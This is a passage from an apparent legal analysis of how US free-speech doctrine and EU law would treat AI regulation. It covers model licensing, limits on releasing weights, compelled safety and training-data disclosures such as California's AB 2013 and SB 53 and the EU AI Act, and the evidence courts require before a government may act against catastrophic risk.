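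A narrower licensing law could list a few dangerous capabilities and require the regulator to approve any model that lacked them. This would be more like drug approval, because the regulator would have little opportunity to object to a model's politics. The resemblance would be closer still for a model that operates machinery or trades shares without anyone reading its output. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit, which later decided *Corley*, let the government require sellers of currency-trading software to register because the sellers told customers to follow its signals without using their own judgment. That reasoning applies less well to a chatbot that gives advice, because users usually think about its answer before acting on it.

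Free speech doctrine could also give a model regulator too little time. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Supreme Court applied *Freedman* to customs officers who seized obscene pictures, and gave the government 14 days to start court proceedings and 60 days to finish them. A standard drug review in the United States takes about ten months. On a timetable similar to the customs one, a model regulator would have to test a frontier model and prepare its case in a couple of weeks, or let the model launch. Legislators who fear a catastrophe would dislike approval by default, but without a firm deadline the regulator could suppress a model by doing nothing.

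Mark and Scher expect administrative law to be a bigger obstacle to licensing than the First Amendment. Congress would have to authorise the scheme explicitly, since the Supreme Court no longer lets agencies infer sweeping powers from vague statutes. The agency would then have to justify its criteria with evidence and usually invite public comment before adopting them, while the models it regulates kept changing.

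### Licensing and prior restraint in Europe

Article 10 allows states to license broadcasting, television and cinema enterprises, a provision that reflects the scarcity of radio frequencies in the early days of broadcasting. But in *Groppera Radio v. Switzerland* (1990), the European Court of Human Rights held that licensing measures must still meet the ordinary conditions for restricting expression. In *Informationsverein Lentia v. Austria* (1993), it found that Austria's public broadcasting monopoly violated Article 10, because the state could have licensed private stations on suitable terms instead.

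To rely on this provision for AI models, a state would have to argue that a chatbot is a kind of broadcaster, which is hard to maintain when each user receives a different answer. Otherwise, it would have to defend the licence as a prior restraint. The leading case is *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991). Peter Wright, a retired British intelligence officer, had written a memoir, *Spycatcher*, and English courts barred two newspapers from reporting his allegations. The Strasbourg court said that its close scrutiny of prior restraints matters especially for the press, because even a short delay may make news worthless.

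By a narrow majority, the judges accepted the *Spycatcher* injunctions for the period before the book came out in the United States in July 1987, when the restraint protected secrets and a pending trial. They unanimously rejected the restraint after that date, because anyone could by then obtain the book. By the same reasoning, a court might accept a limit on releasing the weights of a model with new and dangerous abilities, but reject it once equally capable weights were freely available elsewhere.

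The Strasbourg court can also be lenient towards licensing that depends on content. In *Wingrove v. United Kingdom* (1996), it let British authorities refuse, on grounds of blasphemy, to certify an 18-minute video about Saint Teresa of Ávila. An American court would almost certainly have ruled for the film-maker. But in *Yıldırım*, which concerned Turkey's blocking of Google Sites, the Strasbourg court said that prior restraints require a legal framework that tightly controls their scope and provides effective judicial review. These conditions resemble those in *Freedman* but lack its strict timetable.

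### The Commission's powers under the AI Act

Unlike the example statute, the EU's AI Act has no general licence for AI models. A developer must notify the European Commission when a model reaches the threshold for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, but it doesn't need permission to launch.

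The Commission can intervene later. Since August 2026, Article 93 has allowed it to tell a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls this a request, but a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge the Commission in the EU courts, which would apply the Charter's proportionality test.

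The Act exempts developers of open-weight models from some documentation duties if they release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk.

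Even then, the Act doesn't forbid the developer to release the weights. The duty to reduce risks may effectively prevent release anyway, because people who download a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein saw the same problem in SB 1047, which would have required a developer that couldn't certify its model as safe to add precautions against misuse. They doubted that anyone could do this for openly released weights. The Act's preamble acknowledges that developers may find compliance harder after an open release. A recall order would stop the developer from distributing more copies but wouldn't affect those already on other people's computers.

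### How the two clauses would fare

The table gives the likely result for each clause as the example statute words it.

| Clause | Categorical approach | Proportionality review | Changes that would help the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence before deployment | Probably struck down, if the court sees deployment as closely tied to expression | Probably struck down for lack of a clear legal basis, since the clause gives no grounds for refusal | A list of dangerous capabilities, a short deadline and a quick appeal |
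| Ban on releasing weights that fail a safety test | Likely to survive if weights are uncovered or the test measures function; doubtful if the test judges text | Could survive if the law defines the test and the evidence links failure to serious harm | A test of what the model can do, access for researchers and regular review as other models catch up |

A better-drafted licence would still have a problem at the necessity stage in Europe. A challenger could argue that a state doesn't need to approve every frontier model in advance, because the AI Act lets the Commission restrict one after launch. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off, so later intervention may protect the public nearly as well. The state would have to show that serious harm could occur in the first days after launch.

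A state defending the release limit has a better answer to the same question, because nobody can recall weights once the public has them. Much of the case for the limit also depends on separate evidence that a released model would cause the harm. The government has a further advantage in an American court, because weights are less obviously speech than a chatbot's conversations with the public. The release limit is therefore easier to defend than the licence under both methods, even though it can permanently remove a model from public use while a licence may only delay it.

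## Compelled disclosure of safety information

The example statute's fourth clause requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. American courts normally treat a duty to convey particular information as a content-based rule, so the clause faces strict scrutiny unless the state can show that it regulates commercial speech. This is true even though the clause doesn't keep any model off the market or change any model's answers, and so looks like the mildest of the five.

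### Two easier tests for commercial speech

Commercial speech usually means speech that only proposes a sale, such as an advertisement. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a state restricting such speech must show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. New York had barred an electricity company from promoting the use of electricity. The Court agreed that saving energy was a substantial interest, but struck down the ban because it also stopped the company from advertising efficient equipment.

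*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) sets a more lenient test for required disclosures. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised for clients injured by a contraceptive device. He promised that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission because an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding facts. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive once a court chooses this test, according to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026).

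The Supreme Court narrowed that test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many run by opponents of abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. By five votes to four, the Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own and because abortion was controversial. Unlicensed centres had to post a different notice, which failed even under *Zauderer* because California had shown only a hypothetical harm and the requirement was too burdensome. For example, a centre with a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to add a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages.

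Since *NIFLA*, companies have often argued that a required disclosure is controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe how the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has dealt with scientific disputes. In 2019 it upheld a city rule requiring phone shops to warn customers about radiation limits. Later panels rejected cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk. A law requiring every chatbot to carry a warning about human extinction would probably fail for the same reason. The example statute's clause is easier to defend because each developer writes its own framework.

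### Reports on content moderation and on risks to children

The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to two California disclosure laws in 2024. AB 587 required large social media companies to tell the state twice a year whether and how their terms of service defined six kinds of content, including hate speech, extremism and disinformation. They also had to report how many posts they had flagged in each category and what they had done about them. The maximum penalty was $15,000 per violation per day. A trial judge upheld the law under *Zauderer*, reasoning that a company only had to describe its existing policies.

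Smith (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, reversed that decision for a unanimous panel. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* (2024) reproduces passages in which he accepted that a company's existing terms of service might be commercial speech. But he distinguished those terms from a company's opinions about them, and AB 587 made companies reveal whether they thought hate speech or disinformation should be a category at all. He also reasoned that the reports were not advertisements and that companies had no economic reason to write them.

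According to Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *9th Circuit* (2024), news organisations supported X because a publisher that must explain its editorial standards to the state may avoid material that would be awkward to explain. At the hearing, one judge asked whether California could make the *San Francisco Chronicle* describe how it planned to balance the opinions on its op-ed page.

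*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a law on websites that children are likely to use. Before offering a new service, a business had to assess the risks to children in writing and take steps to reduce those risks. The state kept these assessments confidential, but the attorney general could demand them. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2024) quotes the court's objection that businesses had to "opine on and mitigate" the risk that children would see harmful material. Unlike the law in *X Corp.*, which left companies free to moderate as they liked, this one also pressed them to remove lawful content.

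Technology & Marketing Law Blog expects the *NetChoice* ruling to help defeat laws that require AI risk assessments. That goes further than the opinion, in which the judges objected to making companies decide which speech was harmful to children but said that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might not create a problem. A developer that reports whether its model can help someone grow a pathogen is also judging what the model says, but against a much narrower standard.

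### California's training data law

xAI's challenge to another California law, AB 2013, is the first major test of these rules for AI. Since 1 January 2026, developers who offer generative AI systems to Californians have had to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* lists the twelve topics the summary must cover. They include where the data came from, roughly how much there is, when the developer collected it, whether it contains copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. A developer must also explain how the data serve the system's purpose and why it cleaned or modified them.

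California's AB 2013 applies to models released since the start of 2022 but doesn't require developers to publish their training data. OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted summaries, and *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes OpenAI's as particularly general. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It said the law compelled it to speak, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague.

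Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. He decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. A hospital might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI claimed that California's real aim was to root out bias and so influence what Grok says. Bernal replied that the language about bias appeared nowhere in the law and came from a trade union federation that supported the bill.

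He then chose *Central Hudson* over *Zauderer*, making the law harder to defend. He was inclined to think the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, but noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* except for misleading advertisements, and AB 2013 wasn't about advertising.

Bernal thought it implausible that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary. But he cautioned that later evidence might show that the summaries had little value or that the law went further than necessary. He also warned that consumers' curiosity alone would not usually justify a disclosure requirement. He wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing", although it had not shown that it was likely to win. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains that the trade secret claim failed at this stage because xAI had described the industry's secrets in general terms without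 showing what was distinctive about its own.

### The appeal

xAI told the Ninth Circuit that Bernal's ruling was "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported in May. It wants strict scrutiny, while California wants the lenient *Zauderer* test. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief for California with 28 scholars and civil society groups, answers xAI's main arguments:

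- xAI says commercial speech is speech that proposes a transaction, which a data summary does not do. The nonprofit replies that the Supreme Court only said commercial speech is "usually" defined that way, and that courts have treated ingredient lists and country-of-origin labels as commercial speech.
- xAI says it has no economic motive to publish the summaries. The brief answers that a drug company has no motive to reveal side effects either, and that disclosure laws exist for information that companies would rather withhold.
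- xAI compares AB 2013 to the law in *X Corp.* The brief replies that developers describe their data in their own words and take no position on a political question.
- xAI would confine *Zauderer* to misleading advertisements. The brief points out that the Ninth Circuit rejected that limit in the phone radiation case.

The comparison with *X Corp.* is strongest for the duty to explain why a developer cleaned its data. The brief says data cleaning is uncontroversial, which is true of deleting duplicates. But a developer might also remove racist or politically extreme material, and explaining why would reveal an editorial judgement of the kind that Paradis thinks the First Amendment protects. A court could block the duty to explain and leave the rest of the law in force.

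Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another brief supporting California. The brief argues for relaxed review of laws that help accurate information about products reach the public. The Center for Investigative Reporting, which is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles, also supports the state, according to Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI's Lawsuit*. News organisations supported the company in *X Corp.*, where the state wanted information about editorial policies, but at least one supports the state in xAI's case, which concerns training data.

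Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger most AI disclosure laws. Even applying the *Central Hudson* test would give companies stronger grounds to sue and delay a law. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI at the hearing on 18 November (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). The court had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

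### Facts and judgements about risk

The judges mentioned two recent Ninth Circuit decisions at that hearing. In *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), the court upheld an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report pricing information to a state agency. *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (2026), decided nine days before the hearing, concerned two California climate laws and is the more useful precedent for safety reports.

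One of the climate laws requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The court applied intermediate scrutiny to the requirement to report emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys, and allowed it to go ahead. It applied strict scrutiny to the requirement to report suppliers' and customers' emissions, because these concern other people's conduct, and found that this requirement probably violates the First Amendment. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would often have had to estimate these emissions, and that the court thought the estimates too inaccurate to justify the requirement.

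The other law, which required reports on how climate change might affect a company's finances, also failed strict scrutiny. A company would have had to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and say how climate change should affect its strategy. The court called these subjective judgements on a politically contested subject. It added that California could encourage voluntary reports or regulate emissions directly. The ruling is preliminary and was not unanimous. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that Judge Mark Bennett, who had also sat in *X Corp.*, would have blocked the emissions reports too, on the grounds that speech doesn't become commercial just because investors find it useful.

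An AI incident report resembles a company's report on its own emissions, since both describe something that has happened. A developer's opinion on whether its next model could cause a catastrophe is closer to a climate-risk report. But developers base these opinions partly on tests they have already run, and the results of those tests are facts. A law requiring developers to publish a model's score on a biology test and the safeguards they had added would be easier to defend than one requiring them to say how likely a disaster was.

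California could also argue that the court's suggestion to regulate emissions directly does not carry over to AI. Emitting carbon dioxide is not protected speech, but a law controlling model outputs would raise a more serious First Amendment problem than a disclosure duty does. The state would have difficulty connecting catastrophic risk to a purchase, because although customers choosing a chatbot may care about its training data, the victims of an AI-enabled pandemic might never have been customers.

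### The three state safety laws

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessment. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours.

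Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly audit from 2028. The law firm Akerman explains that an independent auditor must check whether a developer has complied with the law and identify material failures. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The bill passed the Illinois House 110–0, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Some trade groups opposed the audits because the field has no agreed standards.

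Akerman thinks SB 315 would probably survive a compelled speech claim, because developers only have to describe their procedures and events that have occurred. It also thinks nobody disputes the importance of having a policy on mass-casualty weapons. Akerman published this analysis before *Sanchez*, a decision that makes the risk assessments harder to defend. All three laws also cover the risk that a model evades its developer's control, which some experts regard as speculative. A developer that agrees with them could object that the law makes it treat the danger as real.

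The table shows how an American court might treat each disclosure after *Sanchez*.

| Disclosure | Closest precedent | Likely test |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of training data | Reports on a company's own emissions (*Sanchez*) | *Central Hudson* or *Zauderer* |
| Safety policies a developer already has | Existing terms of service (*X Corp.*) | *Central Hudson* or *Zauderer* |
| Report of an incident | Reports on a company's own emissions (*Sanchez*) | *Central Hudson* or *Zauderer*, if it counts as commercial speech |
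| Prediction of catastrophic risk | Climate-risk reports (*Sanchez*) | Strict scrutiny |
| Summary of an auditor's findings | No close match | Unclear, since the developer publishes someone else's opinion |

A safety framework is harder to classify than the table suggests. A developer that already has one could publish it much as a social media company posts its terms of service. But the state laws require developers to have a framework that covers listed topics, including the level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous. A developer that had never set such a threshold would have to form an opinion and publish it. The law would be safest from a First Amendment challenge if it let a developer say it had no policy on a topic, though that would make the law less useful.

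The outcome of disputes over incident reporting could also depend on whose conduct a developer has to report. A developer that reports the theft of model weights from its servers is describing an event in its own business. But if a stranger downloads open weights and misuses them elsewhere, a duty to investigate and report the misuse would resemble the failed duty to estimate suppliers' emissions. A law could avoid this problem by covering only incidents the developer knows about.

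### Public statements and confidential filings

SB 53 makes developers publish their frameworks but lets them remove trade secrets. Incident reports go to the state's emergency services office, and the public can't request them. These limits on disclosure would weaken a trade secret claim against SB 53 like the one xAI made against AB 2013, and they spare companies from making a public statement they disagree with.

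Keeping a report confidential doesn't settle the First Amendment question. The risk assessments in *NetChoice* were confidential, as were the donor lists that charities had to file in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, and courts ruled against both laws. Confidentiality may also make it harder to classify a report as commercial speech. Courts review commercial disclosures leniently because such disclosures give buyers useful information, which a confidential report to an emergency agency doesn't do.

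A state could answer that governments have always collected facts to do their work, from tax returns to accident reports. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment firm's claim that it should not have to reveal its holdings to the securities regulator. A confidential incident report fits that tradition well, but a confidential essay on the developer's views on the future of AI fits less well, because an official could use it to identify companies that disagree with the government.

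### What the AI Act makes developers disclose

Under the EU's AI Act, most safety information goes to regulators. Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, on request. The developer must also explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products with it. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce those risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Officials must protect any trade secrets they receive.

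A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how developers can meet these duties. Developers who follow it send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. xAI said it would sign the code's safety chapter but objected to other parts, including the rules on copyright.

Training data is the main exception to this preference for confidential filing. Every provider must publish a summary of its training data, and the Commission's template for that summary requires more detail than AB 2013 expressly does. Providers must name large public datasets and list the top 10 percent of internet domains they took material from, measured by amount of content.

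### Labelling cases in the EU courts

No EU court has ruled on whether these duties violate freedom of expression, but the Court of Justice has decided two leading cases on product labels. In *Neptune Distribution* (2015), a French company had compared the salt content of its sparkling mineral water favourably with that of milk. The comparison counted only table salt, although most of the sodium in the water came from sodium bicarbonate. French officials told the company to remove such claims. The Court accepted that freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business both protected the label, but upheld the restriction. It reasoned that a literally true claim can still mislead consumers, and that the legislature could act without scientific certainty that this form of sodium was harmful.

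In *Philip Morris Brands* (2016), the Court considered EU rules that require warnings on 65 percent of the front and back of cigarette packs. The rules also forbid some statements on packaging, even true ones, such as a claim that a product contains no additives. The Court treated the ban on statements as a restriction of expression. It upheld the ban because companies could still communicate in other ways, which left the essence of the right intact, and because protecting health outweighed their interest. It also upheld the size of the warnings, which it reviewed under the general principle of proportionality.

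Both cases show how little weight the Court gives to commercial expression when health is at stake. American litigation over cigarette warnings took longer. A federal appeals court struck down the first set of graphic warnings in 2012, and another upheld a new set under *Zauderer* in 2024. But the harm from tobacco is proven, and no company in either EU case had to explain its own opinions.

Europe has no settled right to stay silent that a developer could rely on. In 1997 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that tobacco warnings did not restrict the manufacturers' freedom of opinion, because readers could see that the message came from someone else. That reasoning would not cover a safety framework, which a developer writes in its own name. In *Gillberg v. Sweden* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights considered a professor who had refused to give other researchers his files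 on children with attention disorders. The court left open whether Article 10 includes a right not to speak, but found that it did not protect his refusal.

Large technology companies have also made little progress with such arguments. In November 2025 the EU's General Court rejected Amazon's challenge to its designation as a very large online platform under the Digital Services Act, which requires such platforms to publish information about advertising and give researchers access to data. Amazon argued that the designation violated its rights, including business freedom, freedom of expression and the protection of confidential information, but the court found that any interference with them was justified.

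A speech claim against the AI Act's documentation duties would therefore be weak, particularly where the information goes only to the regulator. A developer would have a stronger case against publication. In *WM and Sovim* (2022), the Court of Justice struck down an EU rule that let anyone look up the owners of companies, because public access went further than necessary to fight money laundering. That case concerned people's privacy, which the Court protects more strongly than business secrets. But a developer could use the same reasoning against the example statute if publishing an incident report would show attackers how to repeat the attack. The state could instead publish the report after the developer had fixed the weakness, or leave out the dangerous details.

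The duty to reduce systemic risk could support a more serious claim. The AI Act defines that risk to include harm to "society as a whole", and the code of practice lists harmful manipulation among the risks developers must address. If the Commission used these provisions to make a developer change how its model discusses politics, the dispute would resemble *NetChoice* more than a labelling case. The Commission would have to identify the harm and explain why a milder change to the model would not be enough.

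## Proof of catastrophic risk and deference on national security

The refusal duty, the licence and the release limit in the example statute are all meant to prevent a disaster that has never happened. A government defending them cannot cite past victims, so the judge must decide how much evidence of future harm is enough. American courts have given several answers since 1951, and the leading EU answer comes from a case about antibiotics in animal feed.

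A hypothetical example makes the answers easier to compare. Suppose a legislature's advisers warn that an AI model could help someone release a pathogen that would kill a million people. They put the chance at 1 in 10,000 a year, though some experts say 1 in 1,000 and others 1 in a million. A refusal duty would halve the chance, whichever estimate is right, but would also block 200,000 lawful answers a year.

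### Gravity discounted by improbability

The Communist Party leaders in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Dennis v. United States* (1951) had organised and taught, but nobody had yet tried to overthrow the government. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Dennis v. United States* recounts that Judge Learned Hand, who heard the case in the lower court, asked how long a government must wait to act after discovering such a conspiracy. He answered with a formula that discounts the gravity of an evil by its improbability. Chief Justice Fred Vinson adopted the formula in an opinion that three other justices joined.

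The table applies that reasoning to the invented pathogen.

| Chance of an attack each year | Expected deaths each year | Expected deaths the refusal duty prevents | Lawful answers blocked per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 4,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 400,000 |

A judge using Hand's formula would probably uphold the duty in the first two rows and might hesitate over the third. But all three rows describe the same model and the same duty, and nobody can check which estimate is right. The government could also win by describing a worse disaster. If the attack could kill all eight billion people alive, an annual chance of 1 in a million would mean 8,000 expected deaths a year.

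Vinson did not apply the discount carefully. He wrote that an attempted revolution was serious enough for Congress to prevent even if it was "doomed from the outset", and he rejected "success or probability of success" as the criterion. His evidence of danger was the party's discipline, uprisings in other countries and tense relations with the Soviet bloc. The trial had produced a 16,000-page record, but the Supreme Court had declined to review whether it proved the leaders' plans.

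### The imminence rule

The Court moved away from this approach in stages. In 1957 it overturned other convictions of Communists because the trial judge had let the jury convict them for mere advocacy. It introduced the imminence rule in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had told a filmed rally that "there might have to be some revengeance taken" if the government kept suppressing white people. Ohio fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison. The Court reversed his conviction because Ohio's law punished mere advocacy.

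The U.S. Supreme Court did not openly overrule *Dennis* in *Brandenburg*. It said in a footnote that *Dennis* had upheld the law because the law already met the new standard, though that standard is hard to find in Vinson's opinion. Justice William Douglas, who had dissented in *Dennis*, wrote more bluntly that the threats in the old cases were "often loud, but always puny", and that nervous judges had made them seem serious.

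Under the imminence rule, the numbers in the table don't matter. Weapon instructions are seldom incitement, so a state usually can't punish a chatbot's account of how to grow a pathogen as incitement, however many deaths the state expects.

The usual reason for requiring imminence is that people can answer bad arguments with better ones if they have time. Justice Louis Brandeis gave that reason in 1927, in an opinion that *Brandenburg* built on. It is a poor reason to protect weapon instructions, because arguing against them doesn't stop them from working. Time still helps in other ways, since the police can investigate a plot and suppliers can refuse to sell dangerous materials. How much the extra time helps depends on whether anyone would notice the plot.

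Mark and Scher think it may be too risky to wait for an AI disaster. They observe that governments usually act after a catastrophe, as the United States did when it created its aviation regulator after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They doubt that a society could recover in the same way from the actions of an AI system smarter than people. But they acknowledge that a scheme to classify AI research might depend on convincing a judge that misaligned AI meets the Pentagon Papers standard.

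### Legislative predictions in *Turner*

American courts are more willing to accept lawmakers' predictions when a law is content-neutral. In 1992 Congress required cable companies to carry local television stations, and systems with more than 12 channels had to set aside up to a third of their capacity. Congress feared that the companies would otherwise drop many stations, which would then decline or close. In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld the requirement 5–4. It said judges owe "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress" and need only check that lawmakers drew reasonable inferences from substantial evidence.

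After years of hearings, Congress had a good deal of evidence. Cable reached at least 60 percent of homes, and only 1 percent of communities had more than one cable system. The ten largest cable companies had raised their share of subscribers from about 42 percent in 1985 to nearly 54 percent in 1989. They earned more if advertisers had fewer stations to choose from, and some had already begun dropping local stations. Later evidence suggested that the typical system left out about 11 percent of local stations in 1989 and between 19 and 31 percent by 1992. Congress was therefore predicting that an existing trend would continue.

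In her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed that Congress deserved deference on complex economic questions. But she insisted that judges had "an independent duty" to examine the government's interests carefully.

*Turner* would help a state defend the release limit if a court treated the safety test as measuring what a model does. The legislature wouldn't have to prove that the chance of an attack was 1 in 10,000, and disagreement among experts wouldn't defeat the law. But the legislature would need evidence for each part of its prediction, including that models are getting better at the relevant tasks and that people without training can use them successfully. A probability guessed by experts would be weaker evidence than the cable figures in *Turner*.

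### Proof of causation in *Brown*

The refusal duty is harder to defend because it probably counts as content-based. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the leading case on evidence for such laws, the U.S. Supreme Court (2011) struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the state had to identify an "actual problem" and show that restricting speech was necessary to solve it. California admitted it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to children. It asked for the deference Congress had received in *Turner*, but Scalia refused because *Turner* concerned a content-neutral law. Under strict scrutiny, he wrote, the state "bears the risk of uncertainty" and "ambiguous proof will not suffice."

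California relied mainly on psychologists who had found correlations between violent games and aggression. Scalia thought the effects were tiny. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete the word "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". A leading researcher, Craig Anderson, had conceded that Bugs Bunny cartoons produced similar effects. California had not restricted cartoons, and its law let a parent, aunt or uncle give a child any game.

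Justice Stephen Breyer reviewed the competing studies himself and would have upheld the ban under strict scrutiny. He admitted that he couldn't say which researchers were right, but thought the legislature was entitled to choose between them. Scalia considered that uncertainty enough to strike down the law.

If a court applied *Brown* literally to the invented pathogen, the refusal duty would fail. Nobody has died in such an attack, so the state could not show a correlation, let alone prove causation. Expert estimates that differ a thousandfold also seem like the ambiguous proof that Scalia rejected.

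A lack of past victims is weaker evidence of safety for a rare disaster than for video games. Millions of children play games, so a large effect on violence should already be visible. If the yearly chance of a pathogen attack were 1 in 1,000, the world would have a 99 percent chance of getting through a decade without one, so a judge couldn't tell from ten years without an attack which expert was right. The state could fairly ask to prove causation in steps, by showing that a model gives untrained people an ability they lacked and that some people want to misuse it. No Supreme Court majority has said whether that would satisfy *Brown*.

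The state would also have to explain why it restricted chatbots but not search engines or textbooks. Its best answer would be evidence that a model helps people more than those sources do, by correcting a user's mistakes or filling in steps that published papers omit.

### The precautionary principle in Europe

The EU courts let lawmakers act before harm is proved when health is at risk. *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002) concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. EU governments banned this use in 1998, fearing that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people. A related group of medicines might then stop working. No one had proved that this would happen, and the EU's scientific committee had advised that the additive posed no immediate risk to public health.

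The General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, upheld the ban. It held that EU law's precautionary principle allows authorities to act before scientists have established whether a risk is real or how serious it is. But they may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, and the scientific data available at the time must support their concern. Experts must first assess the risk as thoroughly as the circumstances allow, and political authorities then decide how much risk society should accept. If those authorities reject their experts' advice, they must give reasons with scientific support at least as strong as the support for that advice.

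Under *Pfizer*, a judge would ask what evidence supports the estimate of 1 in 10,000 for the invented pathogen. If laboratory tests showed that models help with difficult steps, lawmakers could act even if experts disagreed about the exact probability. If the estimate came only from a survey of opinions, the risk might be too hypothetical. Alexy's reliability score also gives weak evidence less weight, but *Pfizer* requires a minimum level of evidence no matter how large the possible death toll. Once the evidence meets that minimum, the government bears much less of the burden of uncertainty under the EU method than under *Brown*.

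The Court of Justice has already applied the principle to speech. In *Neptune Distribution*, it let the EU restrict a claim about sodium on mineral water even though scientists were uncertain about the health risk. But the case concerned a company's advertising, and consumers could still learn about sodium elsewhere.

A court should hesitate before extending *Pfizer*, in which the judges looked only for obvious errors in a decision about farming and trade. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice said lawmakers have less discretion when they seriously interfere with fundamental rights, and it struck down a law requiring telecoms companies to store data about everyone's calls. Serious limits on what people may read should face similarly close review.

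When a government restricts speech as a precaution, it can also make its own mistakes harder to discover. Scientists could keep studying antibiotics after the ban on virginiamycin, but a law against discussing the dangers of AI would make it harder to learn that those dangers were exaggerated. Cass Sunstein objects to the precautionary principle more generally, arguing that precautions create risks of their own. A filter that blocks a doctor's question about an infection could lead to deaths.

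These objections are much stronger against a rule on persuasive or misleading answers than against a narrow rule on weapon instructions. The harm feared from weapon instructions is physical, and scientists can still study how much a model helps. The harm from persuasive or misleading answers depends on what people come to believe, and the government may have its own reasons for disliking those beliefs.

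### What the government had to prove in *Holder*

A year before *Brown*, the Supreme Court accepted much weaker evidence in a national security case, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. The case involved the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers, which Justia describes as combining political and humanitarian work with terrorist attacks. An American nonprofit wanted to teach the Kurdish group how to use international law peacefully. The Court held, six to three, that the government could make this a crime.

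Chief Justice John Roberts was concerned that support would free the groups' resources for violence. The Investigative Project on Terrorism's *Supreme Court Upholds Material Support Law* also quotes him as saying that support "helps lend legitimacy to foreign terrorist groups", which makes it easier for them to recruit members and raise money. He added that American help for the Kurdish group would strain relations with Turkey, an ally.

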